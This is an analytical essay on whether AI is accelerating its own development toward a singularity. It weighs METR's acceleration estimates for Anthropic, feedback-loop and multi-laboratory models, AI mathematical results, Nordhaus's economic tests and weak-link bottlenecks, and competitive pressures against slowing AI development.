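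OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this one started at 1 per cent or less and cannot keep growing at that rate indefinitely. The figure shows how much more of its research computing OpenAI devoted to help from AI, but it does not measure how much research that help produced.

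### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to the company's data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and use of AI for 11 weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work but gets free use of AI companies' models.

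According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

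Estimates of the acceleration depend on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the main estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

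Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from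 future models.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Capability also depends on training compute, which has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. If researchers and experimental computing contribute equally to new algorithms, progress depends on the square root of each, so tripling it with the same computing takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, adds that faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, and gives a very uncertain estimate of about tenfold for the effect on researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The two figures are close, but the staff's is another self-assessment, and Cotra's depends on how much researchers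 and computing each contribute.

To sustain this pace, AI's contribution has to keep growing, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of human researchers is growing no faster than before. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trains with rewards to work through problems at length. No one attributed that to AI research assistants at the time. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024, and its jump in late 2025 looks similar, with fairly steady progress before and after. Anthropic may have received the same benefit later. If so, the pace should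 now stay roughly constant, while on Cotra's account it should keep rising. METR's figure is an average over about a year, so it cannot show which is happening.

### Prediction error and longer tasks

OpenAI has published evidence of a speed-up at an earlier stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed prediction error as a shared basis for safety limits and decided that the need for such limits outweighed the risk of helping competitors. OpenAI tested how well 13 models released since 2022 predicted a fixed sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty, fell by about 2 per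 cent a year until February 2026 and by about 14 per cent a year afterwards. Its logarithm fell by 0.022 a year in the first period and 0.156 a year in the second, 7.1 times as fast.

This measure is harder to game than many benchmarks, but it does not show why the error fell faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The line bends when OpenAI released a model that its president had described in much the same way. Computing power that OpenAI had not yet used for this stage would explain the rapid gains that followed. The post presents this as the hypothesis that others should have to disprove. If it is correct, the rate of improvement should fall again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

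Prediction error also misses much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve in reply to OpenAI's, points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal prediction errors but capability scores of 127 and 149. Prediction error may also change without a matching change in capability. OpenAI's prediction error has broken its trend, but two broader measures of capability have not broken theirs. On 5 December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet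 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025, while public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the two figures are comparable, the horizon doubled every four months or so on average, and the current pace is only slightly faster. But the comparison is loose, because METR has changed its tasks to keep up with the models. Steadily growing investment could also produce a constant doubling time without AI speeding up its own development. To show self-sustaining acceleration, the doubling time would have to keep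 shrinking while the numbers of people and chips stayed the same.

### How far short is the loop?

In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, publishing the same month, estimated that less than a doubling in strength would be enough.

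METR's November figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each gain then leads to another half as large, and the total approaches twice the original gain. Steady outside growth in people and chips likewise produces twice the progress it would without AI's help. In general, a loop with a fraction s of the strength it needs eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s). A doubled pace can therefore come from a loop well below the threshold, and the pace would then level off at double.

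The table converts METR's estimates using this formula. The conversion assumes that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, as METR guesses, and that the loop has already had its full effect.

| METR's estimate of the new pace | Pace due to AI | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old pace (lowest) | 1.08 times | 0.07 | 13 times |
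| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.32 times | 0.24 | 4 times |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic, main estimate) | 1.72 times | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 2.9 times (highest) | 2.52 times | 0.60 | 1.7 times |

If Naam means the same thing by strength, his range falls between the two most cautious rows, and METR's main estimate suggests that he was too pessimistic by a factor of two or more. The loop is stronger than these figures suggest if it is still taking effect. It is weaker, and Naam could be right, if Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from a better training method, as nostalgebraist suspects. No row reaches the threshold of one, but the table could not have shown that the threshold had been passed, because the formula always gives a strength below one for a finite pace.

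The loop could also stop strengthening if AI researchers ran short of computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, used data from leading AI laboratories to estimate how easily researchers can make up for such a shortage. In their basic calculation, labour was a good substitute for computing power, but when they accounted for useful experiments growing along with the largest models, the laboratories needed both. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

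How much additional research labour speeds up progress depends on how easily it can replace computing. Suppose AI provides ten times as much research labour but no additional chips. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, and the laboratory already uses all its chips, progress does not speed up. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and computing contribute equally, progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast. If labour can easily replace computing, the gain is larger.

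Better judgement would ease the shortage of computing, because researchers who choose experiments well need fewer of them. Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent win rate against human researchers suggests that AI could help in this way, but the win rate does not measure how much computing the model's choices would save. Results from small experiments also do not always hold for very large models.

### Cycles that cannot shrink to nothing

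Even a loop that passed the threshold need not lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the usual growth equation leaves out a range of possibilities between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives an example:

dA/dt = A · log A

If A starts at 2, it is 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. It outgrows every exponential curve, yet it is finite on every date. Evidence that AI progress was faster than exponential would therefore not show that it would reach infinity in a finite time.

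Ord also considers the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once round the feedback loop. A better model cannot help design its successor until developers have finished training it. If each cycle takes six months, there are only 20 cycles in ten years, and 20 finite improvements make a finite total, however large they are. Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into the time available. Training runs alone make this difficult, because outside estimates put the largest at three to four months, according to gw. Developers can improve the software around a model between training runs, but running experiments and building new computers also take time. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when the generation time cannot fall any further.

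This rules out a strict singularity more firmly than it rules out an extreme speed-up. If the first six-month cycle doubled a model's capability, the second multiplied it by four, the third by eight and so on, capability would grow about two-millionfold in three years. Vinge's singularity and Good's intelligence explosion could still happen, since neither requires capability to reach infinity.

Another problem Ord raises is that many recent models leave out gains in intelligence. They assume that AI can already do research as well as people, then calculate how fast its efficiency would improve. More efficient AI means more workers running on the same chips. If all the workers are AI, the feedback elasticity in Jones's model rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which is above one when λ is greater than β. Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio of λ to β, the return to research, at about one, so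 on their figures even fully automating research would leave the outcome on the border between steady growth and acceleration. These models describe a "labour explosion", in which the workers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord treats this as a lower limit, because a laboratory could also use its AI workers to make AI more intelligent.

### Can many laboratories do together what none can do alone?

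The strong claim concerns the whole economic and technological system, so the feedback does not have to happen inside one company. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences has modelled several developers that learn from one another. In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, each laboratory has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for an infectious disease:

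R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and other obstacles on the way to the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of a gain fade from cycle to cycle if R is below one and grow if it is above one.

In the basic model, more money or computing speeds up progress without changing R, because a laboratory that does more research also reaches the harder problems sooner. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of self-amplification. Self-amplifying progress can also be slow. If R is 1.1 and a cycle lasts six months, feedback can increase a gain by at most 21 per cent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes. R can also fall below one if research becomes much harder, so acceleration may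 stop until somebody makes a major discovery.

Burtsev then allows laboratories to benefit from each other's gains. Suppose there are two, and a gain of one unit at either leads to 0.6 units there in the next cycle and 0.5 units at the other. An isolated laboratory's gain would shrink from 1 to 0.6, then to 0.36. If both start with a gain of one unit, however, each gains 1.1 units in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after, so together they sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. With more than two laboratories and unequal transfers, the long-run growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transfers. Gains can pass between companies through published research, shared software, employees who change jobs, and models that anyone can buy.

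A distributed process can therefore pass the feedback test even if no single company does. Nobody has to plan the result, and the companies can be competitors. This is the best theoretical support so far for looking at the whole system, as defenders of the strong claim want to do. Even if Anthropic falls short, as METR's figures imply, the industry could still pass.

But the theorem shows only what would happen if the transfers were large enough, and Burtsev chose the numbers in his scenarios for illustration. The model may also overstate the benefit of sharing, because if two laboratories discover the same trick in the same month, neither gains anything from the other's discovery. In the one available comparison, METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 for Anthropic's models to 1.4 for models from all developers. If gains were spreading quickly, the industry should be keeping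 up better with Anthropic. METR offers other explanations for the gap, including that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Competition encourages these transfers by giving companies a reason to copy each other and to sell their best models, which rival researchers can then use. But it also gives companies a reason to keep discoveries secret, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. The better they do this, the more each company has to rely on its own loop of AI improving AI.

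## Do science and the economy show a singularity in progress?

Two people who lead AI companies say that the singularity has already begun. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". His main reason was that AI had begun to help people build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described a loop in which the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and he expected robots to build other robots before long. People argued heatedly about his claim on social media, according to Fortune (2025).

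Altman predicted that systems able to reach new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. He also described progress in the singularity as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like this from every point, so an inventor in 1900 could have said the same. His description therefore doesn't show whether a takeoff began in 2025, in 1900 or not at all.

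Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more testable account in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains the text, which includes the sentence "The singularity is here". Clark quoted Vinge and said that the most important consequence would be faster progress across science, not only in AI. Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026) reports that he compared today's ten million or so researchers with a possible billion virtual scientists.

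Clark expects this general acceleration "in the coming years", so his criterion is partly a forecast. His evidence from 2026 is that AI can now work at the frontier of several sciences. It has solved old problems in mathematics, designed viruses from scratch, proposed new drugs and operated laboratory equipment. He stresses that most of these uses rely on the same kind of general model, so one improvement could help many fields.

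Both men have a financial interest in being believed. Clark's fortune was $15.5 billion in September, according to Huxiu. He told readers that he was both narrating events in AI and helping to cause them. But he also called for stricter regulation and, if necessary, slower development, though investors would prefer a different message.

### What AI has proved

The best evidence for Clark's view comes from mathematics. Patel, quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), notes that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Patel adds that three years earlier, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers.

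*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists results from the months that followed. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Claude had managed only a partial result, a better bound on how many of the function's zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places them all. In the same week as the full proof, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about which algebraic problems computers can solve efficiently.

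People did different amounts of the work. A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas Google's Cogentic, a team of AI agents, produced six papers and posted them in a single day, with no human involvement after the initial prompt. One presents a proof that any whole number can be factored at a speed that mathematicians had long assumed possible but could not prove.

In Vinge's account, greater-than-human intelligence drives progress during a singularity. This now happens in parts of mathematics, where AI has settled questions that the best mathematicians could not. People still direct the design of new models, so this isn't yet the intelligence explosion that Good described.

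Bauschard argues that the process is already self-reinforcing, since AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. His most relevant example is matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI. With the method taught in schools, multiplying two square matrices takes eight times as much work when their width doubles. With the best theoretical methods known before October, it would take about 5.2 times as much. An OpenAI proof lowered that figure to about 4.8.

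But these figures show only how the work grows with the size of the matrices. They leave out a constant factor, which can be so large that a method saves no time on any matrix people use. Bauschard says the constant in Google's factoring result is far too large for the result to threaten encryption. So although such proofs are strong evidence of what AI can do, they are weak evidence that its discoveries are already making AI better.

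### Is mathematics typical of science?

Patel says AI has succeeded in mathematics because people can check the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice. He expects rapid progress in AI research too, because he thinks it has the same advantages. Much of science lacks these advantages. A computer can check a formal proof without an experiment, but a new drug has to be tried on patients.

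Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test. If AI could design it in a day, the drug would still take eight years to reach patients, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast. Robots that run laboratories could shorten some of the testing, as Clark hopes, but they could not make a slow disease progress faster. AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, so the same number of trials would produce more medicines.

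Physics is a mixed case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) mentions a paper in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems. Bauschard says that a Stanford physicist spent months working with the same model on a proposal to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. Other physicists can quickly check the mathematics of such a proposal, but only observation can show whether it describes nature correctly.

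AI can be useful even where nobody can check the answer mechanically. A historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. Other historians will have to weigh the evidence, but finding a good candidate so quickly could save months of work.

Progress in AI research could also fail to carry over to other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings on Anthropic concern only how far AI is automating AI research. They don't show that a system superhuman at this research would soon match the best experts at nearly all mental work. To do that, it might need data that are scarce outside AI research, or need to master tasks where success is hard to define. Tadepalli finds the second obstacle plausible but has no firm view on it. By Clark's criterion, mathematics and programming have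 sped up, but we can't yet say that science as a whole has.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If science as a whole does speed up, the effect should eventually appear in the economy. The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus devised tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). The paper starts from the point that people need food and other physical goods as well as information, and that making them takes labour, energy and materials as well as computing. Rapid progress in computing therefore transforms the economy only if information can readily replace these other inputs.

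The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labour with computing. If it is one, a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing relative to labour leads firms to raise the ratio of computing to labour by 1 per cent, and the share of spending on each stays the same. If it is above one, spending shifts towards the input that is improving faster, and growth speeds up. If it is below one, spending shifts towards the input that is improving more slowly, and growth eventually falls to that input's pace.

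Nordhaus simulated an economy in which labour stayed constant, machines improved by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity was 1.25. Growth looked unremarkable for decades and became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rose very fast, because output grew faster than workers' share of it shrank. Nordhaus dates the singularity from when growth passes 20 per cent a year. At that point in the simulation, capital's share of income was about 80 per cent.

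Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. The table combines the 2017 version's tests with two others, on the price of capital and on wages, from *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the 2021 article.

| Test | Why it matters | Result then |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour (elasticity above one)? | If not, scarce labour holds growth back | Unclear: about one |
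| Is productivity growth accelerating? | Each improvement should help to bring about others | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Machines would be doing more of the work | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000; it would reach 80% in about 2100 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Improving machines would accumulate rapidly | No: the ratio was slowly falling |
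| Is information capital, such as computers and software, a growing part of all capital? | It should eventually make up nearly all of it | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate |
| Is productivity accelerating outside information technology? | Gains that official figures miss in computing should show up in the industries that use it | No |
| Are capital goods becoming very cheap? | Machines would be making machines | Only slowly, apart from computers |
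| Is wage growth accelerating? | Pay should soar with output | No: it was slowing |
| Do consumers spend a growing share on goods that are rapidly getting cheaper? | Their spending would move towards fast-improving industries | No: the share fell slightly |

The last test is about faster growth rather than a singularity, because in Nordhaus's model consumers' choices alone could not make growth unlimited. He concluded from all the tests together that the singularity was not near.

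The projected dates deserve less trust than the other results because Nordhaus extended present trends at a steady pace, which is bound to give too late a date if the process speeds up. In the earlier example of growth with a feedback elasticity of 1.5, the level rose from 1 to 4 in ten years and reached 400 in year 19. A straight line through the first ten years would take about 1,300 more years to reach 400. One participant in the online discussion objected that Nordhaus used fairly little data, all of it short-term, and a model with very strong assumptions. Another agreed that the tests counted against an early singularity but still thought there was a meaningful chance of one.

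### What newer figures add

Nordhaus's data stop in 2015 or earlier, before businesses began using today's AI. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that capital's share of income in private business in the United States rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. That is about 0.4 percentage points a year, slightly slower than the rise Nordhaus found. At that pace, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in about 2120.

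Output growth shows no break with the past. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), describes American growth as stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Growth would have to be ten times as fast to pass Nordhaus's threshold. The long average could hide a recent change in productivity, but not one close to the scale of a singularity.

Computing is the clear exception. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Nordhaus measures information capital by its monetary value, so falling prices offset part of this increase. But even if the price of computing still fell by 53 per cent a year, its average rate from 1940 to 2014, the value of the stock would grow by about half each year. This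 strengthens one of Nordhaus's two positive results and fits the heavy borrowing and spending by AI companies.

The evidence on substitution between capital and labour has become less favourable to a singularity. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity, well below the value of one that Nordhaus could not rule out. But an estimate based on past data may miss the effect of machines learning to do entirely new tasks, which depends on how many tasks still need a person.

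Their model also raises doubts about how informative Nordhaus's tests are. In one version, growth accelerates although capital's share of income hardly changes. In another comparison, an economy that will one day automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will. The economy's failure to pass Nordhaus's tests is therefore good evidence that it has not yet reached a singularity, but much weaker evidence that no process leading to one has begun.

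### Harder ideas and more researchers

Growth could lag behind AI's abilities because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Clark himself says that research productivity has been falling in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. Jones and Tonetti base this part of their model on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, one of them Jones. The stock of ideas, Q, grows according to

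dQ/dt = q · R / Q²

where R is research effort and q is a constant. Percentage growth is therefore proportional to R/Q³. When the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

Clark's billion virtual scientists would be about a hundred times today's number of researchers. Suppose the stock of ideas is growing by 1 per cent a year when research effort rises a hundredfold and stays there. Growth would jump to 100 per cent a year, and the stock would double in a little over two years instead of about seventy. But growth would then slow, returning to 1 per cent after 33 years. By then the stock would be 4.6 times its original size, compared with 1.4 times if growth had stayed at 1 per cent.

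This assumes that the virtual scientists have enough laboratories and don't duplicate one another's work. Even so, it shows that Clark could be right about science even if the strong claim is false, because one huge increase in the number of researchers produces a burst of progress rather than self-sustaining growth.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

Jones and Tonetti's main explanation for slow growth is what they call weak links. Most production requires many different tasks, and being extremely good at one of them doesn't make up for being slow at another. An architect whose computer draws plans instantly still has to wait for the builders. In their model, if machines perform some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

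(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks accounted for, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of output. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive tasks, meaning those that someone could do remotely on a computer, account for about a third.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
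|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. A gain in output of only 19 per cent from unlimited thinking seems surprisingly small. It is this low partly because the calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent. That is still modest for an economy with unlimited mental work, and it would happen only once.

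The long-run results depend on how fast machines take over further tasks. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the gap everywhere matches the computer industry's 9.5 points, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060. But incomes become infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may stay human for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

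These projections are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". If private business automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

### More code, but few more releases

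Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has already changed it so much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They had records of when the developers used AI, and compared those who adopted it with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180 per cent with agents that work by themselves.

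The gain was smaller at stages closer to a finished product. Coding activity rose by 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total app use did not increase. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to Jones and Tonetti's preferred figure.

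Computers can check work more easily in programming than in most fields, so if human decisions limit progress even there, we should expect them to matter at least as much in medicine or construction. But app use is a poor measure of value, because people have limited time to spend on their phones, and companies may never release the software they write for their own staff. Agents may also take over testing and release, as they have taken over much of the coding, and the old estimate of the elasticity would then be a poor guide to the work that remains.

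### Explosive growth at 13 per cent

Davidson and colleagues reach a very different conclusion from a model in which AI helps produce goods, improve algorithms and design better chips. Greater output pays for more computing power, which runs more AI workers, who raise output again. They calculate that the long-run growth rate doubles once AI can do 8 per cent of the tasks in every sector, and that growth becomes explosive at 13 per cent. Automation matters most in computer hardware research, where automating a task has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods.

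The low threshold depends on the Cobb–Douglas assumption about how tasks combine, which sets the elasticity of substitution at one. If AI accounts for 13 per cent of costs, ten times as many AI workers increase output by about 35 per cent and a hundred times as many by 82 per cent, and output keeps rising without limit as more are added. With the same cost share and Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, even infinitely many AI workers would add only about 6 per cent, because the human tasks would limit output.

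Davidson and colleagues state this assumption and regard bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI. They argue that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough to offset the bottlenecks. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode. But if AI did all software research and a small fraction of the work elsewhere, a rough calculation that ignores bottlenecks puts the singularity within six years. Anton Korinek, a co-author, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

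*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to weak links. In both models, bottlenecks slow growth and automating everything could make it explode, but the models differ on the effects of partial automation. Current evidence favours the lower elasticity, which makes the 13 per cent figure a poor forecast. A more useful indicator is how quickly AI takes over the tasks that now hold up the rest, such as deciding what software to build or whether a drug is safe.

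### Has the singularity been postponed?

Two days after Clark's lecture, the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that the singularity was still far off. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away. Most of the post reprints *Singularity draft review*, his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book.

Quiggin's argument depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy 2.8 times as much, their total spending on it rises by about 40 per cent. Computing then takes up more and more of the economy, and growth speeds up towards the pace of progress in computing. If people buy only 1.4 times as much, spending falls by about 30 per cent, and computing eventually becomes almost free and hardly matters to growth. Steady growth continues only if purchases rise almost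 exactly in proportion to the fall in price, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. He thought in 2005 that demand responded slightly more than proportionately.

One reason the economy might stay near the knife-edge, he suggested, is that steady improvement in many fields might eventually require exponentially more computing, as it did in weather forecasting. Mathematics has not followed that pattern lately, since AI went from a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis to a complete proof in three months. The comparison with fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away, no longer fits superhuman AI, at least in mathematics. Neither development undermines his economic argument, because AI can be superhuman at proofs without leading the rest of the economy to buy much more computing.

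Quiggin was more cautious when he reposted the review at the end of November. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) contrasts an economy taken over by superintelligent agents with one in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves many other fields largely unaffected. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" and links to a chart suggesting that spending on AI models has levelled off, but says no one can tell for sure. If he is right, most of the money invested in giant data centres will be lost. A few months of flat spending could also reflect price cuts or customers waiting for new models, so it is too early to treat the figures as a measure of lasting demand.

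The blogger and economist Noah Smith has come to doubt that debates about AI safety should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. He has a good case, because AI's existing abilities can change the world even if they never lead to one. Clark notes that the same progress in coding has made models better at both defending and attacking computer systems. Jones argues that weak links may bring the dangers forward while delaying the benefits. Growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back, but an attacker needs to break only one link. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could do great damage to the financial system while the economy was still growing by 2 per cent a year.

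## Does the process continue when people try to stop it?

The persistence test is whether the growth of intelligence recovers from obstacles. It is hard to apply to AI because no government has yet set a binding limit on how capable the leading developers may make their models. The available evidence comes from weaker obstacles, other technologies that people stopped, and periods when AI research lost funding.

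### Why competitors find it hard to stop

Competition could keep AI advancing even if none of the competitors wanted it to. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. The others then have to make the same sacrifice to keep up, and everyone ends up worse off. Alexander's example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution losses. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. If every farm runs a filter for $300 a month, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every owner has the same incentive to do this, and if they all do, their profits fall back to zero.

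Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume complete selfishness, and that making people 95 per cent selfish would help a lot. In the lake example, that would not be enough by itself. An owner who gave other people's losses a twentieth of the weight of his own would count the $999 his waste costs them as about $50, while switching off his filter would save him $299. But owners who care even that little might each pay $10 a month for an inspector, and a fine of more than $299 would then keep the filters running.

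Alexander also says that such competitions are held back partly because competitors usually have to please customers or voters. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could weaken this restraint. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms have needed workers and customers, which has given ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote. If AI did the work and fought the wars, a government could fund itself by taxing data centres and ignore its citizens with little loss, as some oil-funded governments already do. Firms that no longer needed workers could also use their wealth to lobby for rules that suited them.

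This would help to explain why the process persists, because each person a machine replaces is one fewer who could refuse to take part. It would not show that the process was directed towards intelligence, since firms run by machines might still pursue only profit. AI companies also still depend on people. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. If they had stopped work instead, their employers could not easily have replaced them.

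### A race between two laboratories

The employees' statement describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A simple game shows how this pressure could keep two laboratories, A and B, from slowing down, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
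| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

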